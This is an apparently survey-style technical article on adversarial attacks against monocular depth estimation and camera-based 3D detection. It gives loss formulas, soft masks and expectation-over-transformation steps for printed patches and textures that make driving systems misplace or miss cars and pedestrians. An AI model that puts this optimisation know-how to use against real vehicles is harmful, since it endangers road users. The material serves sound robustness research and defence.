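# Adversarial attacks on monocular depth estimation and 3D object perception

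## How a camera image becomes depth and 3D boxes

An adversarial attack on depth estimation or 3D object perception is a deliberate change to a scene, or to the camera's image of it, that makes a neural network miscalculate where things are. Cars with driver assistance, delivery robots and drones use these networks to estimate the distance to each surface and the positions of nearby vehicles and people. The right printed pattern on the back of a truck can make the network place the truck many metres too far away, or miss it. Other attacks make the network detect an obstacle on an empty road.

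Many of these attacks target monocular depth estimation (MDE), which predicts the distance to every pixel from a single image. MDE is appealing largely because it needs only one cheap camera. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) described the first attack on MDE to use printed patterns in real scenes, and argued that the task is inherently vulnerable because networks depend too heavily on cues other than depth itself.

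### One picture, many possible scenes

A camera records the direction light comes from and not how far the light has travelled. In the simplest camera model, an object of height H at distance Z appears h pixels tall:

h = f · H / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 720, a car 1.5 m tall at a distance of 10 m is 108 pixels tall in the image. A 3 m truck at 20 m and a 15 cm toy car at 1 m are also 108 pixels tall. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), calls the problem ill-posed because scenes of different scale can produce identical images.

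The lens also makes depth ambiguous. Liu and colleagues render one room with several virtual cameras, and two of them, with different fields of view and at different distances from the scene, produce images that look much the same. A network that outputs depth in metres must therefore either be given the focal length or estimate it.

Glass causes a third problem, because a line of sight through a window meets two surfaces and both distances are correct. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, labelled 3,161 photographs of such scenes and found that leading depth models differ in which surface's depth they predict. This ambiguity is rare on opaque surfaces such as bodywork.

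### The cues that fill the gap

People judge distance in photographs all the time, and vision scientists have catalogued how. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, work with six cues:

- Elevation: objects on the ground lie closer to the horizon the farther away they are.
- Light and shadow: a cast shadow shows where an object sits.
- Occlusion: the nearer object hides part of the farther one.
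- Perspective: parallel lines converge.
- Familiar size: a car that looks small is probably far off.
- Texture gradient: a surface pattern looks finer with distance.

Two of these give a distance in metres by simple arithmetic. Familiar size does so by turning the formula above around, Z = f · H / h, provided that the network has in effect learned how tall cars are. Elevation needs no knowledge of the object at all. If the camera sits at height Y above a flat road and looks straight ahead, a point on the road that appears y pixels below the horizon lies at

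Z = f · Y / y

With a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera height of 1.65 m, a tyre that touches the road 170 pixels below the horizon is 720 × 1.65 / 170, or about 7 m, away. At 85 pixels below the horizon, it is about 14 m away. A one-pixel error matters more the closer the contact point is to the horizon. It shifts the estimate by 4 cm at 7 m, but by about 3 m at 59 m, where the contact point is 20 pixels below the horizon.

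In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which of the two formulas a real network follows. They took MonoDepth, a network trained on the German driving dataset KITTI, cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them back at positions and sizes that matched up to three times the original distance. When position and size changed together, the distance estimates were accurate. When only the position changed, the estimates still tracked the distance, with more scatter and a slight overestimate. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same.

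The formula requires an accurate estimate of the horizon's position, but MonoDepth corrected for only 60 to 70 per cent of a shift in camera pitch, so tilting the camera changed its distance estimates for obstacles. The network also needed a clear edge where an object meets the ground. A fridge and a dog pasted onto the road disappeared into the road surface in the depth map until van Dijk and de Croon painted a dark shadow beneath them. A car reduced to its bottom and side edges still appeared almost whole in the depth map.

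A pattern in the middle of a car's rear can change the estimated depth, although the edge rule suggests it should hardly matter. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues put an optimised patch there and changed the estimated depth of an area larger than the patch. The edge rule therefore describes how one network treats ordinary images and does not cover optimised patterns.

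It is less clear how far the finding carries over to newer networks. Danier and colleagues tested 20 large vision models on six depth cues. For each cue, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal features and checked whether it could solve a task built around that cue. Depth Anything V2, a dedicated depth model, came first overall, no model did well on all six cues, and models pre-trained on single images were weak on texture gradient. But a probe shows only that the features contain information about a cue, whereas the cut-and-paste test showed that MonoDepth's depth output depends on that information. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the latter kind of test to models that answer questions about pictures, using rendered scenes in which size and vertical position can agree or conflict with true depth.

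Context beyond the object counts too, and since kerbs and lane markings carry perspective, an attacker can also work on the surroundings.

### Relative, metric and inverse depth

Metric depth is given in metres, while relative depth is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. If D is a valid relative depth map, so is αD + β for any positive α. A robot can use a relative map to work out that the pedestrian is nearer than the van, but that is not enough to decide when to brake.

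Networks that predict depth in metres handle the focal length in different ways. UniDepthV2 and Depth Pro estimate the camera's properties from the image. The metric version of Depth Anything 3 (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns from distances rescaled to a single standard focal length.

Many networks output inverse depth, which is one divided by distance. Disparity, the sideways shift of a point between two stereo images, is proportional to it. On a flat road, inverse depth is y / (f · Y), so it rises from zero at the horizon in equal steps per pixel row down the image. Distant objects have small values that lie close together, so a drop of 0.02 changes an object's estimated depth from 5 m to about 5.6 m, but another's from 20 m to about 33 m. Cheng and colleagues make a vehicle appear farther away by pushing the inverse depth over its whole area towards zero, as do Zheng, Lin and colleagues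 (2024) in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*.

Depth Anything V2 predicts disparity, whereas the monocular model of Depth Anything 3 predicts depth. Converting between the two is trivial for metric outputs but not for relative outputs with an unknown shift, so anyone who repeats an older attack on these models has to work out the conversion first. Similarly, a relative model's error can't be expressed in metres until someone fixes the scale.

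### Training without measured distances

Accurate distance labels are expensive, so many depth networks learn from plain video or stereo pairs. The trick is to let the network rebuild one view from another. For a video it works like this:

1. The depth network predicts a depth map for the current frame.
2. A second network estimates how the camera moved between this frame and a neighbouring one.
3. With depth and motion known, geometry gives the place in the neighbouring frame where each pixel of the current frame should appear. In symbols, p′ ~ K · T · D(p) · K⁻¹ · p, where K holds the focal length and image centre, T is the camera motion and D(p) is the predicted depth at pixel p.
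4. The program copies the colours from those places, which yields a reconstruction of the current frame, and compares it with the real one. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.

With a stereo pair the second network is unnecessary, since the offset between the two cameras is fixed.

*Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (2023) writes out the comparison for a baseline that follows Monodepth2, one of the most attacked depth networks:

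error = 0.15 · |I − Î| + 0.425 · (1 − SSIM(I, Î))

I is the real frame, Î is the reconstruction, and SSIM is a standard score for how well two image regions match in brightness, contrast and structure. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018) explains two refinements that Monodepth2 added. A pixel may be visible in one neighbouring frame and hidden in another, so the loss takes the smallest error over the neighbouring frames instead of the average. The loss also leaves out pixels that look the same from frame to frame. A car driving ahead at the camera's speed stays in the same place in the image, as an infinitely distant point would, so including its pixels would train the network to predict a false depth.

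Video alone cannot determine the scale of a scene, because doubling every distance and the camera's motion would produce the same reconstructed image. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* recovers distances in metres by adding the vehicle's speed as a weak training signal. Stereo training recovers them from the known distance between the cameras.

Any cue that leads to a good reconstruction on ordinary roads lowers this loss, including the height in the image where an object touches the ground. Training does not particularly favor cues that are hard to forge.

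### Old victims and current models

The network under attack is called the victim model. Cheng and colleagues attacked Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth. Zheng and colleagues attacked the same three and RobustDepth, which is trained on simulated bad weather. All four models date from before 2024 and are small by present standards.

Since then the field has moved to foundation models, large networks trained on varied data so that they work on almost any photograph. The first Depth Anything was trained on 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images. Later models include Depth Anything V2, MoGe-2, UniDepthV2 and Depth Pro.

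A related family of models reconstructs the whole scene from one or more images in a single pass. VGGT predicts camera positions, depth maps and 3D points together. Depth Anything 3 outputs a depth map and a ray map, which gives the origin and direction of each pixel's viewing ray. A pixel's 3D point is the ray's origin plus depth times direction. Lin and colleagues report that Depth Anything 3 beats VGGT by 23.6 per cent on average in geometric accuracy. *SpatialBench* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 41 model variants, with depth from a single frame as one of the settings.

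*On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) found that DUSt3R (an earlier model of this kind), VGGT and Depth Anything 3 match points between views internally and encode the geometric relation between two cameras. In tests on VGGT, it also found that the model uses learned priors to fill in matches for hidden parts. The geometry needs at least two views, so with one image Depth Anything 3 reduces to ordinary monocular estimation. It then relies on the old cues, and the ambiguity between the toy car and the truck returns.

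### From pixels to boxes

A vehicle's planning software mostly works with objects, so a 3D detector outputs boxes, each with a class, a position, a size and a heading. It can produce these boxes in several ways.

One way to produce 3D boxes is to convert the depth map into a point cloud. Software projects every pixel along its viewing ray to the predicted distance, and a detector built for laser data takes the resulting points, called pseudo-LiDAR, as input. Errors in depth therefore become errors in the points' positions. If the network places a car at 16 m instead of 10 m, its points land 6 m too far back. If only part of the car shifts, the points no longer form the shape of a car, and the detector may miss it.

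Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, sort the other camera detectors into three groups. Direct monocular detectors such as FCOS3D predict boxes from one image without building a point cloud. The other two groups combine several cameras into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a top-down grid of the surroundings from which the network predicts boxes. BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate depth for each pixel and use it to place image features on the grid. DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer skip the depth map and instead start from candidate objects or grid cells in 3D space, then gather the image features that correspond to them. Depth is still ambiguous for these detectors, because the views from a car's cameras overlap only a little and most objects appear in a single image.

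LiDAR measures distance directly by timing the return of laser pulses. LiDAR-based detectors take a sparse point cloud as input, so a printed colour pattern has little effect on them, and an attacker has to alter shapes or laser returns instead. Fusion detectors combine cameras with LiDAR, often on a shared bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid.

### What counts as an attack, and how studies score it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In a digital attack, the attacker adds a change r of limited size to the image x, producing x′ = x + r. In a physical attack, the attacker controls only something in the scene, such as a patch or an object's paint. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access and often has to optimise the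 pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target model.

Depth attacks have two main measures. Let dᵢ be the depth predicted at pixel i of the target without the attack, d′ᵢ the depth predicted with it, and n the number of target pixels.

Mean depth error = (1/n) · Σ |d′ᵢ − dᵢ|

Affected-area ratio = (1/n) · (number of pixels with |d′ᵢ − dᵢ| ≥ τ)

Attacks with the same mean error can have different ratios of affected pixels. Suppose the threshold τ is 10 m, as in Cheng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues. If the estimated depth changes by 30 m for 30 per cent of a car's pixels and stays the same for the rest, the mean error is 9 m and the ratio is 30 per cent. If it changes by 9 m for every pixel, the mean error is still 9 m, but the ratio is zero. *APARATE* (2023), another patch attack, counts a pixel as affected at a change of 0.1 for close objects and 0.01 for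 far ones, so its percentages can't be compared with theirs. Both measures also compare the network's estimates under attack with its original estimates rather than the true distance, so an attack that happened to correct a bad estimate would still count as causing an error.

The attack success rate is the fraction of cases tried in which the attack reached its goal. The goal may be a missed car or a wrong class, so the rate means little unless the goal is stated.

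For detectors the usual measure is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence a box needs raises recall and usually costs precision, and AP summarises the trade-off as the area under the curve:

AP = ∫ precision(r) dr, for recall r from 0 to 1

The nuScenes benchmark, a large driving dataset, ignores the part of the curve where recall or precision is below 10 per cent and rescales the rest. It counts a match when the centres of the two boxes lie close enough on the ground plane, and averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and over object classes to get the mean, mAP. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) then adds five average errors e for the matched boxes, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (whether a car is parked, for instance):

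NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))]

Half the score thus depends on finding objects and half on describing them well. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the larger BEVFormer model reached an mAP of 0.346 and an NDS of 0.413 on clean images, which implies an average of about 0.48 out of 1 for the five descriptive terms. If an attack shifts a car's box by 6 m, the box falls beyond every distance limit. Unless it lands on another car, the real car then counts as missed and the shifted box as a false alarm.

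## The attacker's goals and limits as an optimisation problem

Training a depth network means adjusting its weights until it predicts well on a fixed set of images. In an attack the weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts something in the picture until the network predicts badly in a chosen way. Most published attacks fit one formula:

choose p from P to minimise E[ L( D( A(s, t(p)) ) ) ]

The pattern p may be a printed patch, the paint on a car or a faint change to every pixel, and P is the set of patterns the attacker can use. The function t models changes in how the pattern appears in the camera image, such as a rotation or a change of light. The function A places the transformed pattern in a scene s, and D is the victim model. The loss L falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants, and E is the average over randomly drawn scenes and transformations. The simplest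 case is a digital attack on one known image, with a single scene and no transformation, where A just adds p to the image.

A white-box attacker uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel of p, to improve the pattern in many small steps.

### Goals as losses

For most goals the attacker writes down a target depth map d* and penalises any distance from it:

L = Σ |Dᵢ − d*ᵢ|, summed over a chosen set of pixels i

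Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, built target maps for nearly all the goals below. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* used two constant targets, 3 m and 150 m.

- Farther: d* is the original prediction times, say, 1.1, or a large constant.
- Nearer: d* is the original prediction times 0.9, or a small constant.
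- Vanished: inside the object's outline, d* takes values interpolated from the depths along its edge, so the background seems to continue through it.
- Moved: d* has the object's depths at another place in the image and background where the object was.
- Invented: d* contains a surface that isn't there, such as a wall from the prediction for another photograph.
- Merely wrong: there is no target map, and the attacker maximises the distance from the true depth.

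An attack can make an obstacle vanish from the depth map in two ways. Wong and colleagues replace a cyclist with road in their target maps. The vanishing loss of Zheng and colleagues instead pushes a car's inverse depth to zero, so the area within the car's outline appears as distant as the sky. The second result is a much odder scene than an empty road, because the road appears to have a hole in it.

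An attacker who only wants the output to be wrong has an easier task than one who wants a particular output, since many outputs will do. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames to fool face recognition. All three wearers avoided recognition as themselves at least 80 per cent of the time, while success at passing for a particular other person ranged from 16 to 88 per cent. For depth, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses the "merely wrong" loss against a model built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. This loss suits a robustness test, but a high error under it doesn't show whether obstacles came out too near or too far, which are very different failures for a car.

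### What the first doubling of distance is worth

Cheng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues push inverse depth towards zero by minimising its mean square over the target's n pixels:

L = (1/n) · Σ (1/Dᵢ)²

If every pixel of a car has a predicted depth of 7 m, the inverse depth is 1/7, or 0.143, and its square is 0.0204. If the attack doubles the predicted depth to 14 m, the square falls to 0.0051. The loss can't go below zero, so this achieves three quarters of the possible reduction. Going from 14 m to 28 m adds another 19 per cent, and going from 28 m to infinity adds the last 6 per cent. A small increase in depth at 14 m reduces the loss by an eighth as much as the same increase at 7 m.

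With a constant target of 150 m and a loss in plain metres, raising the predicted depth from 7 m to 14 m covers 7 of the 143 m to the target, or about 5 per cent. Each metre closer to the target reduces the loss by the same amount.

The inverse-depth loss therefore puts most weight on the pixels that still look close. For the car at 7 m, an uneven result might move half the pixels to 28 m and leave the rest at 7 m, while an even result might move them all to 14 m. The loss is 0.0108 for the uneven result and 0.0051 for the even one, so the optimisation favours the even one. But the uneven result has the higher mean depth error (10.5 m against 7 m) and the higher affected-area ratio at a 10 m threshold (50 per cent against zero). The published scores can thus rank two patterns in the opposite order to the loss. The even result may also be more dangerous, because it moves the car back as a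 block and leaves its shape plausible.

### Limits as constraints and penalties

Digital attacks usually have a norm bound, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker enforces the bound by clipping the pattern after every optimisation step. Cheng and colleagues reject such bounds for physical attacks, because a change that small doesn't survive printing and photographing. Sharif and colleagues instead require that the attacker be able to make the change in the physical world, without control over how the camera turns the scene into pixels, and that people nearby not notice an attack.

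**Expectation over transformation.** A pattern optimised for one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) proposed expectation over transformation (EoT) to address this. EoT is the average E over t in the formula above. Each optimisation step draws a new batch of random transformations, averages the loss over them and updates the pattern once. For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering the textured object from a random viewpoint.

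"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested EoT on image classifiers. For 1,000 2D images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4 per cent of the time on average. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the figure was 83.4 per cent. The classifier also labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a 3D-printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

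A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change. The average colour difference per pixel, in a colour space built to match human perception, was about a hundred times greater for the 3D objects than for the flat images. EoT optimises an average, so a pattern can do well overall and still fail from some viewpoints, as the baseball did. Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range, and note that the method fails when the range is too wide for any single pattern or the permitted change is too small.

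The random draws must also be physically possible. Cheng and colleagues paste a photographed car into driving scenes at random sizes and compute its vertical position from its size, so that a smaller car sits nearer the horizon. This matters particularly for depth estimation, because a car pasted at the wrong height would give the network a false elevation cue, and the attacker would be optimising for scenes that could not occur.

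**Printability and smoothness.** Printers can't reproduce every colour. Athalye and colleagues treated colour errors as one more random transformation. Depth attacks more often add a penalty that goes back to the work on spectacle frames. With C as the set of printable colours, it adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest of them:

L_print = Σ min |pᵢⱼ − c|, with the minimum over c in C

A second penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

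L_smooth = Σ √[ (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ]

From a distance, one camera pixel covers many printed ones and averages them, so a fine black-and-white checkerboard arrives as grey. The smoothness term steers the optimisation away from detail that the camera would lose. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* and Zheng and colleagues minimise the same weighted sum:

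L_total = L_depth + α · L_print + β · L_smooth

These terms are soft limits, unlike clipping. A pattern may contain unprintable colours if they lower the depth loss by enough, and the weights α and β determine how much is enough. Zheng and colleagues also restrict C to ten randomly chosen colours to make the texture less conspicuous.

**Natural appearance.** Attackers use stand-ins for what a passer-by finds normal, because no formula captures it. Cheng and colleagues minimise L_depth + L_size + λ · L_style, where L_size shrinks the patch and L_style compares the patch's features in an image network with those of a picture of rust or dirt. A larger λ gives a more natural patch and usually a weaker attack.

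Limited access to the model changes how an attacker can search the permitted patterns, but not which patterns are permitted. Without gradients, an attacker can add a little random noise to the input, subtract the same noise from the original input, and compare the two outputs to see which direction is worse for the model. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this against networks that build a 3D scene from two photographs. The attack kept each pixel's change within 8/255 and, to shorten the search, altered only the coarse components of the image, 9 of every 64. The search still took 10,000 rounds, with 40 noise samples in each.

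Such searches can also find patches. *BadPart* (2024) reports a 43.5 per cent relative distance error on Google's online service for portrait depth after 50,000 queries. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, project each candidate light pattern onto a real object instead of simulating transformations. They score the resulting depth estimate and use an evolutionary search to propose the next candidates. In their experiments, parts of objects disappeared from the depth map.

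### Where pixels change and where errors count

These formulas involve two sets of pixels, those the attacker may alter and those over which the loss sums the depth error. The two sets can differ because a network's depth estimate at one pixel depends on a wide area around it.

With a change mask M and a counting mask K, each equal to 1 inside its region and 0 outside, the attack on a picture x is:

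x′ = x · (1 − M) + p · M

L = Σ Kᵢ · (1/Dᵢ(x′))²

K can be large even when M is small. *Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020) describes patches covering about 0.5 to 2 per cent of a KITTI image, with a loss meant to disturb the whole depth map.

| Attack | Where pixels may change | Where the error counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* | Patch | Patch |
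| Cheng and colleagues | Patch | Whole object |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whole object | Whole object |
| *Monocular Depth Estimators* | Patch | Whole image |
| Wong and colleagues, removal from outside | Everything except the object | Whole image |

A patch-oriented loss counts error only on the patch, while an object-oriented loss counts it over the whole target. Both terms specify K, the mask for where error is counted, but not M, the mask for where the pattern is placed. Cheng and colleagues kept the patch but counted error over the whole target. Zheng and colleagues also counted error over the whole target, and extended the pattern over the entire vehicle. So when a whole-object texture beats a patch trained with a patch-oriented loss, the gain may come from the extra painted area, the different loss or both. A fair test would change only one mask at a time to separate these effects.

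### Rewriting the depth map of a single image

Wong and colleagues tested how many of the goals an attacker can reach with nearly invisible changes under favourable digital conditions. The attacker had full access to the network, tailored each change to one known image and, in most tests, could alter any pixel. The main targets were Monodepth and Monodepth2, tested on 200 KITTI driving scenes.

They first tried a loss from attacks on semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class. That loss has two parts, one pushing the output away from the original answer and one pulling it towards the target. For classes the two parts cooperate, because the probabilities add up to one and whatever "road" loses, other classes gain. Depth has no such fixed total. Suppose a wall is at 10 m, the target is 11 m and the loss uses squared differences. The combined loss for a predicted depth d is

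(d − 11)² − (d − 10)² = 21 − 2d

It keeps falling as d grows, so the optimisation runs straight past 11 m. In their tests the borrowed loss did overshoot, with consistently higher errors than a simpler one that keeps only the pull towards the target. The simpler method works like this:

1. Start with no change, v = 0.
2. Clip every value in v to between −ξ and ξ, where ξ is the norm bound.
3. Add v to the image, run the network and compute the loss |D(x + v) − d*| / d*.
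4. Move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 500 times in all, and clip once more at the end.

The score is the relative error measured from the attacker's target, so a low number means a successful attack. Without an attack, the error for a target 10 per cent nearer or farther would be 9 to 11 per cent. At a bound of 0.02, the attack reduced it to below about 0.5 per cent. At a bound of 0.002, an error of about 3 per cent remained, so the prediction had moved about two thirds of the way to the target. That smaller bound is about half a brightness step, too fine for an ordinary image file to store faithfully, so the result is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a usable attack. With the larger bound, the attack could shift the predicted scene 30 per cent nearer or farther with an error of about 1 per cent. At 45 per cent, the average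 error stayed below 2 per cent, but results varied much more between images.

Wong and colleagues also showed 28 people 40 pairs of images and asked whether the images in each pair were the same. Twenty pairs contained an image altered at the 0.02 bound, and participants spotted one of these pairs on average.

**Changing the layout.** Mirroring the predicted scene left to right took about twice the average pixel change of a 10 per cent rescaling. Turning it upside down largely failed, with an error of about 15 per cent even at the 0.02 bound, and in the failed cases parts of the cars and road stayed at the bottom of the depth map. The likely reason is that the network uses height in the image as a cue to depth. Given upside-down photographs, Monodepth2 still placed the bottom half, now sky, close to the camera. For an indoor network trained on more varied layouts, a vertical flip was easier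 than a horizontal one, although the test used only 20 indoor images. An attacker's options thus depend on the regularities in the training data as well as on the size of the change.

Replacing the prediction with that of a different street worked too. Cars disappeared, and walls and vegetation appeared along open roads.

Altering one object while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged was harder than altering the whole scene. When the attack aimed to change distance by 10 per cent, the predicted distances of vehicles and vegetation came within about 1 per cent of the target, but those of people and traffic signs came only within about 6 per cent.

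When the attack could change any part of the image to remove a single pedestrian or cyclist, most of the change fell on the person and some fell far away. Wong and colleagues then restricted the attack to the person's own pixels, which made some people disappear completely and others only around the outside. Parts of the person still disappeared when the attack could change only the pixels outside them. These results are example images without a success rate, so they show that the surroundings can affect an object's estimated depth, but not how often that is enough to hide someone. The attack could also move objects. Moving a cyclist sideways by about 8 per cent of the image put them directly in front of the car, and moving a car upwards by about 42 per cent left it in the air.

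A change optimised for one network did not transfer between Monodepth and PackNet, which differ in architecture and training loss. It transferred partly between the closely related Monodepth and Monodepth2, but less so as the bound on its size grew, perhaps because a larger change fits one model's peculiarities more closely. When the attackers optimised one change for both Monodepth models at once, it misled each model as much as a change made for that model alone. Networks can therefore share weaknesses, and an attacker who can list the likely target networks can search for those weaknesses. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* optimises a patch for two networks at once by adding their depth losses, but the patch has a weaker effect on the more complex network.

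Wong and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the practical danger was low, because the image changes did not transfer between models and took about 12 seconds per image to compute. Blurring the image weakened their effect but did not remove it. The models they attacked are now old. According to Liu and colleagues, current depth models start from large pretrained networks such as DINOv2, DINOv3 or Stable Diffusion, so the error figures don't carry over directly. Transfer still looks difficult, since Qiao and colleagues found in 2026 that a change made for one reconstruction model barely affected another, but the argument about computing time has held up less well.

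### When several views must agree

Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, attack the reconstruction model VGGT. The attacker now chooses a separate change δ for each of T images, all within the same bound, and one loss covers the joint output:

L = average of ‖q‖ over all predicted 3D points q

Minimising this pulls every point towards the origin of the coordinate system, which for VGGT is the first camera's position. It is an extreme form of the "nearer" goal.

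Instead of optimising each scene from scratch, they trained a second network, a generator, that looks at all the images and outputs all the changes in one pass. Training took about 20 days on one graphics card. After that, an attack takes 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for step-by-step optimisation. They measure damage as the Chamfer distance, which averages how far each point in one cloud lies from the nearest point in the other. On CO3D, a dataset of everyday objects filmed from many sides, the distances between the clean and attacked clouds were:

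| Method | 1 view | 8 views | 25 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| One fixed pattern for every image | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
| Optimisation per scene, 20 steps | 1.889 | 1.958 | 2.00 |
| Generator | 1.995 | 2.011 | 2.047 |

A fixed pattern did no better than noise. The generator matched or slightly beat the 20-step attack in eleven of the twelve settings. Giving VGGT more views did not protect it, even with 25 photographs.

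The views do correct one another when the changes to them are uncoordinated. The generator has an attention mechanism that lets the change for one image depend on all the others. When Song and colleagues removed it, the attack weakened as views were added, and with 32 views VGGT recovered a fragmented but recognisable shape. With few views the mechanism made little difference, raising the distance only from 1.68 to 1.75 when averaged over one, two and four views. Although the loss did not include depth maps or camera positions, the attack degraded them too, because VGGT computes all its outputs from shared features.

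The distances need careful reading because random noise alone reaches about a third of the generator's score, and uniformly shrinking the whole cloud would also lower the loss. A robot that knows the true distance between its cameras could undo such shrinking by rescaling, although the broken shapes in the example images show that more than shrinking took place. The attack also changes the images by more than Wong and colleagues allowed. The reported image quality of 29.8 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 8 brightness steps out of 255, compared with their maximum of 5.

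Structure-from-motion, an older reconstruction method, finds matching points in different photographs and computes the camera positions from them. *PoInit-of-View* (2026) attacks it by making the views subtly inconsistent, which produces false matches. These put 3D points in the wrong places and cause errors in the camera positions and the final model. An attack on VGGT instead needs the views to support the same false scene.

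All of this assumes that the attacker can edit each image file separately. An attacker who paints a car can choose only one pattern, which each camera captures from a different angle. The attacker must therefore optimise a single pattern p to work from all of those angles, instead of choosing T separate perturbations δ.

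## Patches fixed to part of an object

A printed patch is the simplest pattern of this kind because it covers only a small, flat area of the car. But if the patch changes the network's depth estimates only in that area, the rest of the car still appears at the right distance. Much of the work on depth patches since 2020 has therefore focused on using a small patch to change the estimated depth of the whole object.

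### An error the size of the patch

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* used a patch-oriented loss to make a pattern that works anywhere in a scene and causes an error only near itself. During optimisation, the patch appeared at random positions in KITTI images, with random changes in size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise and perspective.

The resulting patches fooled a fairly simple network, both as digital overlays and as prints in real scenes. A print still worked when rotated by 15 degrees. These results are example images without error values.

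A more complex network, one of the best on KITTI at the time, was harder to fool. The printed "far" patch had almost no effect on it near the bottom of the image but worked near the top. This network's depth estimates are closely tied to height in the image, a cue that counteracts a "far" patch near the bottom and reinforces one near the top.

The study also mapped how far a patch's influence might reach. For each pixel u of the depth map, it added up the slopes of the predicted depth with respect to all the image values I under the patch:

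H(u) = | Σ ∂D(u)/∂I(i) |, summed over patch pixels i and their colour channels

H was large only around the patch, in the same area where the actual patches changed the depth. The formula adds the slopes with their signs before taking the absolute value, so H measures the effect of brightening every patch pixel slightly by the same amount. A pattern that brightens some pixels and darkens others could have a strong effect where H is close to zero, so the formula doesn't rule out an effect on distant pixels. A loss that counts only patch pixels does not steer the optimisation towards such a pattern.

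A different map showed which parts of the image the network relied on to estimate depth at the patch's location. Without a patch, the network relied on a wide area around that location, but with one it relied mostly on the patch itself. The pattern thus works partly by making the network rely less on the surroundings, which would otherwise give the right distance.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) presents an attack on networks that estimate depth from two cameras. The goal is still to maximize the error within the patch region.

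### Optimising for the whole car

Cheng and colleagues wanted a patch small and ordinary enough to stay on a car without attracting attention, so they needed more effect from less area. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Paste the current patch onto a photograph of the target object, such as the rear of a car.
2. Vary the object's size, rotation and colours at random, and paste it into a random KITTI street scene at a height that fits its size.
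3. Run the depth network and average the squared inverse depth over the whole object.
4. Add penalties for a large patch and for an unnatural appearance.
5. Adjust the patch's colours and borders to lower the total.

The height in step 2 follows from the camera geometry. If a car of real height H appears s pixels tall, and the camera sits at height Y above a flat road, the car must touch the road

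y = s · Y / H

pixels below the horizon. The focal length cancels out. With a camera at 1.65 m and a car 1.5 m tall, a car that appears 108 pixels tall touches the road 119 pixels below the horizon. If the random resizing halves it to 54 pixels, the contact point has to move up to 59 pixels below the horizon.

**Finding the region.** Where the patch sits on the car also matters, and Cheng and colleagues let the optimisation choose. An ordinary mask is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. Its borders have no useful gradient, because a tiny shift changes nothing until a whole pixel flips. They replaced it with a soft version:

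m(i, j) = ¼ · [1 − tanh(i − t) · tanh(i − b)] · [1 − tanh(j − l) · tanh(j − r)]

Here i and j are a pixel's row and column, and t, b, l and r are the positions of the top, bottom, left and right borders. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Well inside the rectangle, both brackets equal 2, so the mask is 1. Well outside, at least one bracket is 0, so the mask is 0. The mask is 0.88 one pixel inside a border, 0.5 on the border and 0.12 one pixel outside. Shifting a border slightly now changes the image slightly, and so changes the loss.

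The rectangle starts by covering the whole photograph of the object and shrinks until it covers a preset share of the target, usually a ninth of the car's rear. The size penalty is proportional to the rectangle's width plus its height. A penalty on area would move the longer sides inward faster and reduce a wide rectangle to a strip.

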